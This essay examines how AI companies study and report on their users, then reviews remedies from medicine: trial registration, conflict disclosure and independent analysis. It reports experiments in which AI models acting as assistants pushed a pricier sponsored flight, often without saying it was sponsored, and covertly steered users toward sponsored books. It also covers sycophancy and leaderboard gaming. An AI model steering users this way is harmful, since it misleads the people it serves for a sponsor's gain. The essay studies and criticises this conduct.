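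OpenAI's stated principles needed less revision. The Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI had no launch test to enforce that rule. Since then it has put more emphasis on user choice. People can now select a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm, and OpenAI describes its planned version for over-18s as "treating adults like adults". These settings are better evidence of what users want than a thumbs-up, because users state it directly. But a user who asks for more warmth hasn't asked to be told that a bad plan is good, and OpenAI still has to decide how the model should respond to the plan.

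### Assistants told to favour a sponsor

An assistant can also work against its users when nobody has misjudged what they want. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a travel company's booking assistant. The system prompt encouraged but did not require the models to prioritise flights from airlines that paid the company a commission. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at little more than half the price.

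Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the newest models in the study, from late 2025, the rate ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus, with GPT-5.1 at 50% and Gemini 3 Pro at 37%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users whose requests suggested a well-paid occupation and to 49% of users who seemed poorer. Instructions to consider only the customer's interests lowered the rate for many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

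In another test, users asked to book a particular flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but in 65% of the cases where models mentioned the sponsored flight, they didn't disclose that it was sponsored. Users could therefore be misled even though the figures were correct, as in the desvenlafaxine article.

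These results measure obedience to a sponsor, not biased inference about users. The company told each model which flights it wanted to sell, and the cheaper flight was plainly better for the customer. The models didn't have to work out what the customer wanted from ambiguous evidence, whereas OpenAI did in April 2025. Wu and colleagues reply that the prompt only made a suggestion, so the results reveal each model's default way of balancing the two interests. That is fair, and rewording the prompt made no significant difference. Still, the incentive came from the prompt, so the experiment can't show whether a model would favour its maker without such a prompt.

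Users can partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) retested two of the OpenAI models and ten open-source ones, and found that a short request added by the user cut sponsored recommendations to zero on the OpenAI models and by a factor of 47 on the others. But users have to know to ask, and the request doesn't help people in financial distress who are offered a predatory loan. Without the request, the open-source models promoted the loan in 958 of 1,000 trials.

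Sponsorship can bias what a company infers about its users when it learns from choices its assistant has influenced. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 people picked an e-book to receive. A random fifth of the catalogue was sponsored. People who used an ordinary search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, close to what chance would produce. People who used a chatbot that promoted those books chose one 61.2% of the time, and most didn't notice the steering. A company that treated these choices as evidence of taste would conclude that its customers strongly preferred the sponsored books, though the experimenters had picked those books at random.

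## What AI companies publish about their own users

AI companies publish some of their research on their users. Outsiders can examine it as they would a sponsored drug trial, by checking who took part, what the company asked them, who interpreted the answers and what the company left out.

### Claude interviews its own users

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic published the results the following March in *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Claude asked a set list of questions with follow-ups tailored to each person, sorted the answers into categories and picked out quotations. Anthropic says that Claude also drafts the questions in studies like this, and that the company's researchers revise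 them and check the analysis.

Claude asked people what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand. The largest group, 19%, wanted it to take over routine tasks so that they could do better work. About 14% wanted help with personal growth or wellbeing, 14% wanted help organising their lives, and 11% wanted more time for family and leisure. When Claude asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards this vision, 81% said yes. The most common worries were that AI is unreliable (27%), that it will harm jobs and the economy (22%) and that people will lose their autonomy (22%).

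Anthropic acknowledges that the participants were active users who had already found Claude worth using. People who had given up on it had little reason to take part. The 81% is therefore a bit like asking patients who have stayed on a drug whether it has ever helped them.

The order of the questions may also have made the answers more positive. Claude asked about people's hopes first, and then whether AI could be developed in ways that would go against those hopes. Anthropic accepts that this may have led people to dwell on the positive, and that people may have put less effort into the later answers. The wording matters too. The question about worries was about how AI might develop, so someone Claude had misled the week before might not have thought to mention it.

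Anthropic argues that the interview's structure can't explain everything. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. If the order of the questions had produced such links, they should have been about equally strong for every subject, but they ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times. That is a reasonable defence of the links, but it doesn't show that the overall balance of hope and worry is right. Anthropic could have tested this by asking about worries first in a random half of the interviews.

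The follow-up questions are a way of inferring people's preferences. Many people began by talking about productivity but gave other priorities when Claude asked what hope lay behind it. For example, Anthropic concludes that people who wanted AI to handle their e-mail really wanted more time with their families. Anthropic may be right, but someone who has just been asked what faster e-mail would make possible can hardly answer "faster e-mail", so the question leads nearly everyone to name a larger goal in life. Anthropic concludes that most of the visions come down to wanting to live better, not simply work faster, and it uses the interviews to inform how it builds Claude.

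Participants were also interviewed by Claude, the product they were judging. One participant, who regretted confiding in Claude during a difficult time with a friend, told it, "I should have talked with that friend, not you." Politeness didn't inhibit this participant, and some people may be franker with a machine than with a person. Others may have been kinder to Claude than they would have been to a human interviewer. Nobody can tell which effect was larger without giving some participants a different interviewer.

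The results also depend on how the answers were coded. When Claude classified people's answers to the question about worries, 27% were worried about unreliability, but 37% mentioned it as a harm somewhere in the interview. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used the same interviews to rate how much more productive people had become, on a scale from 1 to 7. A 1 meant less productive, a 2 meant no change, and 3 to 7 were all gains. One person whose work AI had ruined and another whose work it had transformed would therefore average 4, a clear gain. Only 3% of people reported no change or a loss, so the lopsided scale can't have moved the average of 5.1 very much. A bigger problem is that 42% gave no clear indication either way, because Claude hadn't asked them directly about productivity.

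The interviews support both sides on whether an assistant should overrule its users. About 12% of people worried that AI is too restricted or paternalistic, and 11% worried that it is too agreeable. A company could cite whichever figure supported what it had already decided to do.

### What the American public told a pollster

At about the same time, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic, which published the results in June (Anthropic, 2026). This sample included people who don't use AI, and YouGov weighted it to match the population aged 16 and over. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

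The public also seemed far more worried than Claude's users.

| Worry | Claude users | All Americans | Americans who use AI at work daily | Americans who don't use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 22% | 64% | 54% | 70% |
| Losing the ability to think for oneself | 16% | 56% | 46% | 62% |

Some of this difference is due to who took part. In the survey, where everyone answered the same question, the share of people who were worried was 16 points lower among daily users than among non-users on both subjects. But even daily users were more than twice as likely to report each worry as the people Claude interviewed. Much of that gap is probably due to the form of the question. YouGov showed people a list of 20 possible harms and counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", whereas Claude's interviewees had to bring up a worry themselves. A company could therefore cite one large, honest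 study to say that a fifth of people worry about AI and jobs, or another to say that two thirds do.

Anthropic describes the fear of dependency as mostly about the future. Only about a fifth of the people who worried about it said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. The worried people who expected disruption make up roughly 11% of all Americans and the unworried people who expected it roughly 15%, so most of those who expected disruption were not worried about dependency. That may be sensible, since an accountant would struggle without spreadsheets and has no reason to worry about it. But it could also mean that the people who rely on AI most are the least likely to see that reliance as dangerous, like the teenage smokers in Imperial Tobacco's research who thought they wouldn't become addicted. The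 survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Risky conversations with good ratings

Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations is more awkward for Anthropic. Claude rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic reports severe ratings in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

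Those rates are for all conversations, about 40% of which involved software development, where the risk is close to zero. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk. That figure is higher partly because it includes moderate cases, but it is still more relevant to somebody asking Claude whether to leave a marriage.

Claude again rated the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on those that humans had rated severe. The true rates could be higher than the published ones, because the first round of screening missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone through. They could also be lower, because the cases are so rare that a few false alarms in every 10,000 conversations would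 account for much of the total.

As the first section described, users gave these risky conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues found that ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't really theirs. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret. But ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have come to believe something false. A company that waited for regret before judging a conversation would therefore miss cases where users still believed something false, such as a conspiracy theory.

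Companies use ratings to train preference models, which predict the answers people will prefer and help guide an assistant's training. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgement. Claude wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and those the preference model rated highest took over the user's judgement about as often as answers chosen at random. So this preference model neither reduced the problem nor made it worse, as the thumbs-up ratings might lead one to fear it would.

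The share of risky conversations in the feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues note that the rise coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but was too gradual for the releases alone to explain. They add that the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Anthropic's summary for general readers mentions the possible change in users but not the two releases. The summary links to the full paper, but most readers will see only the summary.

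### Heavy use and loneliness

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies on ChatGPT and emotional wellbeing. OpenAI automatically analysed nearly 40 million interactions and surveyed some of the users. The MIT team ran a preregistered experiment in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The team randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation.

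People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more and to socialise less. The researchers stated this plainly in their abstract, which MIT Media Lab's *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely* quotes. The joint summary for the public, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), begins its findings by saying that emotional engagement is rare. The next few points mention heavy use only for voice mode or for particular kinds of conversation. The general finding, that extended daily use "was also associated with worse outcomes", comes near the end of the fifth of six points, where a reader could easily miss that loneliness was one of those outcomes.

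Cathy Mengying Fang, a co-author at MIT, warned against treating the link as cause and effect, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. Her caution is justified, because the experimenters randomised the voice and the type of conversation but let people decide how much to use ChatGPT, and lonely people may use it more. The choice of comparator also limited what the study could test, as it does in a drug trial. Every group used ChatGPT, so the experiment could compare one version with another, but not with going without.

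### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon made the missing comparison in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked the websites of common AI assistants and checked whether people were still sending messages to ChatGPT.

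Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. People in that group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state, general psychological wellbeing or time spent working. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

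About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. OpenAI's finding that emotional use is rare is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because an assistant may affect people's social lives even if they never confide in it.

The result also complicates what Claude's users told Anthropic. Many hoped that AI would free up time for family and friends, and some said it had. In the experiment, people who gave up AI saw more of others, and there was no sign that they worked longer. The two studies covered different people, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But users can easily notice an hour that AI saved them. They are less likely to notice that they missed a conversation with a colleague because AI answered their question, and they can't tell an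 interviewer about an effect they haven't noticed.

The experiment also has weaknesses. Participants knew what they had given up, so their expectations could have influenced their answers, an objection Meta also raised about Project Mercury. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey of the main experiment, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because only the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found. When a sample is too small for the effect being measured, a statistically significant estimate is often too high. They also departed from their preregistered analysis by using data from every survey instead of only the first and last, but they report that an analysis closer to the original plan gave estimates of similar size.

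Two weeks after the experiment, people in the two-week group reported much lower AI use than the others reported, but usage records, which only about half the participants shared, showed no significant difference. A real difference could have gone undetected with so few records. But because the study was about giving up AI, people may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. That possibility is a reason for particular caution about the loneliness results, which were also self-reported.

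The benefit of stopping didn't depend on how much time people had spent with AI each day, though it was larger for those who had used ChatGPT for longer. If heavy daily use were the cause of loneliness, heavy users should have gained the most from stopping. The link OpenAI and MIT found between heavy use and loneliness may therefore be partly due to lonely people using ChatGPT more.

### The studies that nobody sees

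Anthropic and OpenAI have both published findings unfavourable to themselves. This is good evidence that neither company suppresses all such findings, but it is little help in estimating how much they may have withheld.

Suppose two companies each publish nine favourable studies and three unfavourable ones. The first has published everything, so a quarter of its studies were unfavourable. The second completed 21 unfavourable studies and published only the three mildest, so 70% of its 30 studies were unfavourable. Outsiders see the same record from both. Turner's team could measure publication bias in antidepressant trials because the FDA had a list of the trials, but no outsider has such a list for AI companies.

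The best-known allegation of withholding concerns OpenAI's economic research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Cunningham's farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had left.

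An OpenAI spokesperson denied the accusation. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects but should build solutions as well as raise problems. That is a respectable aim for a company whose products may cause the problems. It could also produce the pattern the critics describe, because the company would take longest to publish findings for which nobody has a solution.

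OpenAI has since published *The AI jobs transition framework*, which warns against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. According to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*, the company's economists put 18% of jobs at high near-term risk from AI. That figure is not good publicity for OpenAI, so it counts against the idea that the company won't publish any bad news about jobs. It doesn't show whether Cunningham's team had other results that the company preferred not to publish.

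Anthropic has tried giving up some control over publication. In 2026 it let three outside groups study aggregate data from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic reports that the contracts limited its review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, so it couldn't block a finding just because it was unwelcome. But readers can't learn anything about the company's own unpublished research from these three projects.

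### The best of 27 models

Companies also advertise how much users prefer their models, and for years the usual source was Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A visitor types in a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these comparisons and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

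Selection like this inflates a score even if every vote is honest. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good. Each one's score is its true value plus random error, and the standard error, *s*, describes the typical size of that error. A single version has a 2.28% chance of scoring more than 2*s* too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

1 − 0.9772²⁷ ≈ 0.46

To get the average for the top scorer, let φ(*x*) be the height of the standard bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) the share of the curve below *x*. One of the 27 versions has to score *x*, and the other 26 have to score less, so

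average error of the best = *s* × ∫ *x* × 27 × φ(*x*) × Φ(*x*)²⁶ d*x* ≈ 2.0*s*

The company can therefore expect its announced score to be about two standard errors above the true score. With three versions, the excess would be only about 0.85 standard errors.

How much this matters depends on the number of votes. If *s* were 10 points, the winner's score would be about 20 points too high. On the scale that such leaderboards normally use, those 20 points would make the winner appear likely to win about 53% of contests against an equally good opponent, a small advantage that can still be enough to change a ranking. More votes would shrink *s*, and scoring the chosen version on a fresh set of votes would remove the bias, because its luck in the first set wouldn't carry over.

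Real versions of a model also differ in quality, and a company is entitled to release its best one. But Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. Meta, for example, entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to voters and released a different one.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which develops competing models and had entered some of them on the site, so they had an interest in the complaint. They disclosed this and also that their models had appeared in fewer contests than they thought fair. But the number of private versions is a count that doesn't depend on their opinion of the site.

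The leaderboard's operators rejected the criticism, replying that any company may submit more models for testing and that publishing scores for models the public can't use makes no sense. Confidentiality before a launch justifies delaying the scores but not deleting them afterwards, which is why Singh and colleagues want every score published and the number of private versions capped. In December 2024, after questions from Cohere's researchers, the operators promised to show models at a consistent rate, but Singh and colleagues report that the rates continued to differ. After the confusion over Llama 4, the operators said they would update their rules to make evaluations fair and reproducible.

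Private testing also gives the companies data from each contest on what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. When the researchers raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70% in a controlled test, its win rate on a set of similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model may have become more useful for such requests, or it may only have learned how to win votes.

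## What registration, disclosure and independent analysis achieved in medicine

Drug companies, like the AI companies on Chatbot Arena, used to be able to run many tests and show the public only the best results. Medicine has three main remedies for this and related problems: researchers register trials in advance, authors disclose who paid them, and someone other than the sponsor controls the analysis. Journals and lawmakers adopted the first two before there was much evidence that either changed results, so their popularity is weak evidence that they work.

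### How registration spread

A trial register lists trials, so outsiders can notice when one never appears in a journal. It also records the primary outcome before anyone knows the results, which matters because most trials measure many outcomes. A useless drug tested on ten unrelated outcomes has about a 22% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement in at least one by luck, compared with 2.5% for a single outcome named in advance.

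A 1997 US law created a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would consider a trial for publication only if researchers had publicly registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule covered trials that began from July 2005, and researchers had to register older ones by September 2005. Registration rose substantially as a result, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials.

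A second US law, passed in 2007, requires many trials to post their results on the register within a year of collecting the main data. It allows registration up to 21 days after a trial starts, which is laxer than the journals' rule. The FDA has done little to enforce the law. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, note that it provides for fines of more than $10,000 a day, but that by April 2023 the FDA had issued only four notices of non-compliance and imposed no fines. Of the finished pre-approval drug trials they looked at, 43.5% had posted results.

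### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease supported by the US government's heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

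The other outcomes in the later trials suggest why. In 12 of the 25, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in nearly half the trials, not far below the old rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Placebos were used in 64% of the later trials and 60% of the earlier ones, so the later trials did not face tougher comparators. A shortage of promising new drugs is also unlikely to be the cause, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the government institute had become much more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore don't claim that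 registration caused the change.

Their list of trials also provides evidence against another explanation, that the later trials used harder tests. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, while later trials more often measured deaths and heart attacks. But the success rate fell just as steeply among trials that measured deaths or events such as strokes, from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21.

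The dates are a bigger problem for the registration theory. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the register opened. Many of them were probably under way before anyone could register them, so registration could only have stopped their researchers from changing the outcome late in the trial.

The study also provides little evidence about sponsors' influence. At least 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry money or donated drugs, and nearly all of them failed to show a benefit. The government shared control of these trials, so the bias that registration removed may have come from the researchers' own wish for a positive result.

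### Registration and the funding effect

Oostrom measured the funding effect directly by comparing the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. In trials published up to 2005, a drug looked 0.22 standard deviations better when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. In later trials the advantage was 0.07. The difference was larger between unregistered trials, where the advantage was 0.19, and registered ones, where it was roughly zero.

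The change after 2005 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the difference between registered and unregistered trials is significant only at the 10% level. The sponsor's advantage shrank gradually, as one would expect if trials begun under the old rules took years to be published. But the 2007 law and a growing willingness to publish failures came in the same period, and Oostrom can't separate their effects from those of registration.

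Decker and Ottaviani looked for a more specific sign of selective reporting. A result is conventionally called statistically significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme when the drug makes no difference, is below 0.05. If researchers report their results honestly, the distribution of p-values should be smooth around that threshold. If they try several analyses and report the best, or leave out near misses, there will be too many results just below 0.05 and too few just above it.

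The analysis covered 10,120 p-values for the primary outcomes of 4,810 pre-approval trials. Among trials registered late, results were about 54% more concentrated just inside the significance threshold than just outside it. Among trials registered by their start date, there was no significant jump at the threshold. Secondary outcomes showed no jump in either group, which makes sense because a trial's success doesn't usually depend on them.

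Careful researchers may both register on time and report honestly, so Decker and Ottaviani also compared trials by the same sponsor. In a narrow band around the significance threshold, 63% of the late-registered results were significant. The share was about 9 points lower for trials registered on time, and about 12 points lower after adjusting for the sponsor and other features of the trial. The 12-point difference is significant only at the 10% level and disappears in some narrower and wider bands. The sample includes only the 9.5% of eligible trials that had posted an exact p-value for a primary outcome. These trials are unusually well reported, and selective reporting may be worse in the rest.

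The main evidence against registration comes from a broader sample of 1,122 trials published in December 2012, which Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017) studied in *Association between trial registration and positive study findings*. Findings were positive in 52% of the registered trials and 61% of the unregistered ones. After adjustment, registered trials were 13% less likely to be positive. But the difference came from trials without industry funding, where the reduction was 25%. Among industry-funded trials there was no significant difference (relative risk 1.03, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.36).

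That suggests registration may not cure the funding effect, but the interval is wide enough to include a useful improvement, and most of the registered trials had registered late. Odutayo and colleagues also looked only at published trials. If registration works mainly by bringing unpublished trials to light, a sample of journal articles will miss most of the benefit. Oostrom, whose data included some unpublished trials, found that such trials account for much of the sponsor's advantage.

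Other comparisons are mostly consistent with Oostrom's but imprecise. In *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016), trials registered late or never tended to report larger benefits than trials of the same question registered on time. The ratio of odds ratios was 0.81 (interval 0.65 to 1.02), so chance could explain the difference. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* found the same pattern in rehabilitation after knee replacement, where nobody is selling a drug.

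Registration probably reduces selective reporting, but it is uncertain how much it reduces the sponsor's advantage. It also can't make a trial fair, because a company that plans to give its rival's drug at a bad dose can register that plan on time and follow it exactly.

### Endpoints that still change

A registered outcome is useful only if the published article reports it. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared 389 published trials with their registry entries. In 130 of them, or a third, at least one primary outcome had changed. Usually the article omitted the registered outcome or replaced it with a new one. Trials with a changed outcome reported effects 16% larger, measured by odds ratios, than trials without one. When Chen and colleagues excluded trials with more than two groups, the difference fell to 4% and was no longer statistically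 significant.

*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 articles and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies have a primary outcome that differs between registration and publication. Some of these changes are harmless, and authors may have disclosed some of them. The rate also varies by field. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites an analysis that found outcome switching in 18% of cancer trials.

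Companies seem to switch primary outcomes less often than academics do. In Chen and colleagues' data, the primary outcome had changed in 20% of trials with purely commercial funding, compared with 37% of those with public funding. Companies also register their trials more reliably. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* reports that 7.8% of industry trials were unregistered or registered late, compared with about a quarter of the others. Among trials not published in a journal, 63% of the industry ones had posted results on a register, while fewer than 2% of the others had.

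Companies follow the rules better than academics and still get more favourable results. This may be partly because they choose a favourable outcome or comparator at the start and have less need to change it later. A rule against changing the plan doesn't remove that advantage.

Registering a trial is mostly free, but somebody has to compare the article with the register, and few people do. In one experiment, medical journals sent peer reviewers information about a study's registration, but this did not reduce discrepancies between the register and the published article. Strict plans can also harm science if they discourage researchers from following up unexpected findings. Researchers can avoid most of this harm by reporting those findings and labelling them as unplanned.

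### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure leaves the conflict in place and relies on the audience to allow for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar seen only briefly and from a distance. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate, others when it was high. In half of the cases where advisers gained from a high estimate, the volunteer knew about the incentive.

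Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16.50 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Clients who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had added, so they made higher estimates and earned less than clients who didn't know.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect clients to apply, or they may feel that it is acceptable to mislead a client who has been warned. The clients' mistake is easier to understand, because knowing that an adviser has a reason to give a high estimate doesn't tell them how many dollars to subtract.

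Students guessing at coins are in a very different situation from doctors reading journals. The advisers had no reputation to protect and would never meet their clients again. Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

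Disclosure can also lead advisers to avoid conflicts of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. When advisers knew they would have to disclose it, most turned it down, and their advice improved. A disclosure rule is therefore more promising where people can refuse the money, as a scientist offered a consulting fee can, than for a company's own researchers, who can't avoid the conflict while they work there.

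### How readers discount a conflicted study

Doctors react to funding statements. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials* (Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues, 2024) describes the summaries as identical except for a randomly assigned statement that the trial had company funding, government funding or no funding. Doctors thought less of a trial's methods when the statement said a company had funded it.

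Doctors were also less willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial than after a government-funded one, with an odds ratio of 0.52. If half the doctors would prescribe the drug after the government's trial, about a third would after the company's. People often summarise this result as doctors being half as willing to prescribe, which can overstate the difference. The doctors discounted company trials whether the methods were strong or weak.

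Hughes and colleagues object to discounting all industry-funded trials, because these trials do well on blinding and on posting results. But in their sample, 82% of industry-funded trials had a positive primary outcome, compared with 54% of other trials, and good methods alone don't explain a gap that large.

In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024) gave economists and a representative sample of Americans short descriptions of research findings, mostly in economics. They asked how much participants trusted the results before and after learning of a conflict of interest. Trust fell by 30% on average, and by 25% among leading economists.

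That drop understates the discount, because readers already suspect that some papers have conflicts before anyone tells them. Suppose trust starts at 100 and falls to 70 when readers learn of a conflict. Barrios and colleagues found that 59% of recent papers in a leading economics journal had one. If readers assume about that share, their starting trust is an average over papers with and without conflicts:

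0.59 × 70 + 0.41 × *N* = 100, so *N* ≈ 143

*N* is how much they would trust a paper they knew had no conflicts. A conflicted paper is therefore worth about 49% as much (70/143). In Barrios and colleagues' own model, conflicted papers are also worth slightly less than half as much.

The kind of conflict mattered more than the sum of money.

| What readers learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
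| The author received $1 million | −44% |
| The data are private and the result suits the company that supplied them | −27% |
| The company kept the right to review the results | −52% |
| The company gave up that right | +12% |

A hundredfold increase in payment reduced trust in the author by only 7 more points, whereas control over the results made a very large difference. Barrios and colleagues think this shows that readers fear motivated reasoning more than outright corruption. Motivated reasoning also affects readers' own judgement. Specialists in competition policy were more forgiving than finance specialists of a conflicted paper on competition, while finance specialists were more forgiving of one on trading.

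These are opinions about how a conflict affects research, and they may be wrong. To check them, Barrios and colleagues reviewed medical studies and found that sponsored research was about 1.4 times as likely to report significant results that favored the sponsor. That supports a discount, but not one of exactly half. People may also discount less in practice than in a survey. The paper cites a study by Christian Leuz and colleagues in which a disclosed conflict made an article only 7% to 16.5% less likely to enter a database of important research for family doctors.

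Disclosure is easy for the people who disclose, but some of its disadvantages fall on others. According to Barrios and colleagues' summary, only 2% of the economists in the survey believed that their peers disclose conflicts adequately. Readers who can't tell which papers have conflicts will distrust all of them somewhat, including those by independent researchers.

### Taking the money without giving up control

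The Health Effects Institute, a non-profit organisation in Boston, tries to take sponsors' money without giving them control of the research. It has studied the health effects of air pollution since 1980, with a core budget funded roughly equally by the US Environmental Protection Agency and makers of vehicles and engines. The regulator and the companies often want opposite answers. An independent board oversees the institute, one committee of scientists chooses the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results. The institute publishes the results regardless of which side they favour.

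The institute's best-known test came in the late 1990s. Two large American studies had linked fine particles in the air to earlier death, and industry groups objected to new rules based on them. The original researchers couldn't release the data publicly because they had promised their subjects confidentiality. The institute chose an outside team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, to check the data and repeat the analysis. In the first study, death rates had been 26% higher in the most polluted of six cities than in the least polluted, and the outside team calculated a difference of 28%.

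The institute has also published corrections that helped the other side. In 2002, researchers it had funded at Johns Hopkins found that a default setting in their statistical software had exaggerated the link between particles and daily deaths. The corrected analyses, which the institute published in 2003, lowered the main estimate by a third to a half.

Both episodes are encouraging, but they are only two cases, and nobody can compare the institute's findings with what the same studies would have found under ordinary industry funding. The arrangement is also slow (the reanalysis took about three years) and hard to copy, because it requires a second funder with enough money and an opposing interest.

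### Outside statisticians and monitoring boards

A cheaper way to separate funding from control is to let the company run the trial and have someone else analyse the data. Hughes and colleagues give two cases where this changed the conclusion. A trial published in 2001 reported that the antidepressant paroxetine worked in teenagers and was generally well tolerated. Independent researchers reanalysed the original data in 2015 and found that the drug did no better than placebo on any outcome specified in advance and carried a risk of serious harm, including suicidal behaviour. Company trials also suggested that the flu drug Tamiflu reduced complications and hospital admissions, and governments stockpiled it. A Cochrane team later found that 60% of the patient data from the main treatment trials had never been published, and that the drug looked less effective once they included the missing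 data.

Researchers chose both drugs because they already had suspicions, so the cases can't show how often an outside analysis would change a typical result. They do show that access to the complete data can expose errors that readers of the article could not find. In the paroxetine case, the correction came 14 years after the article was published.

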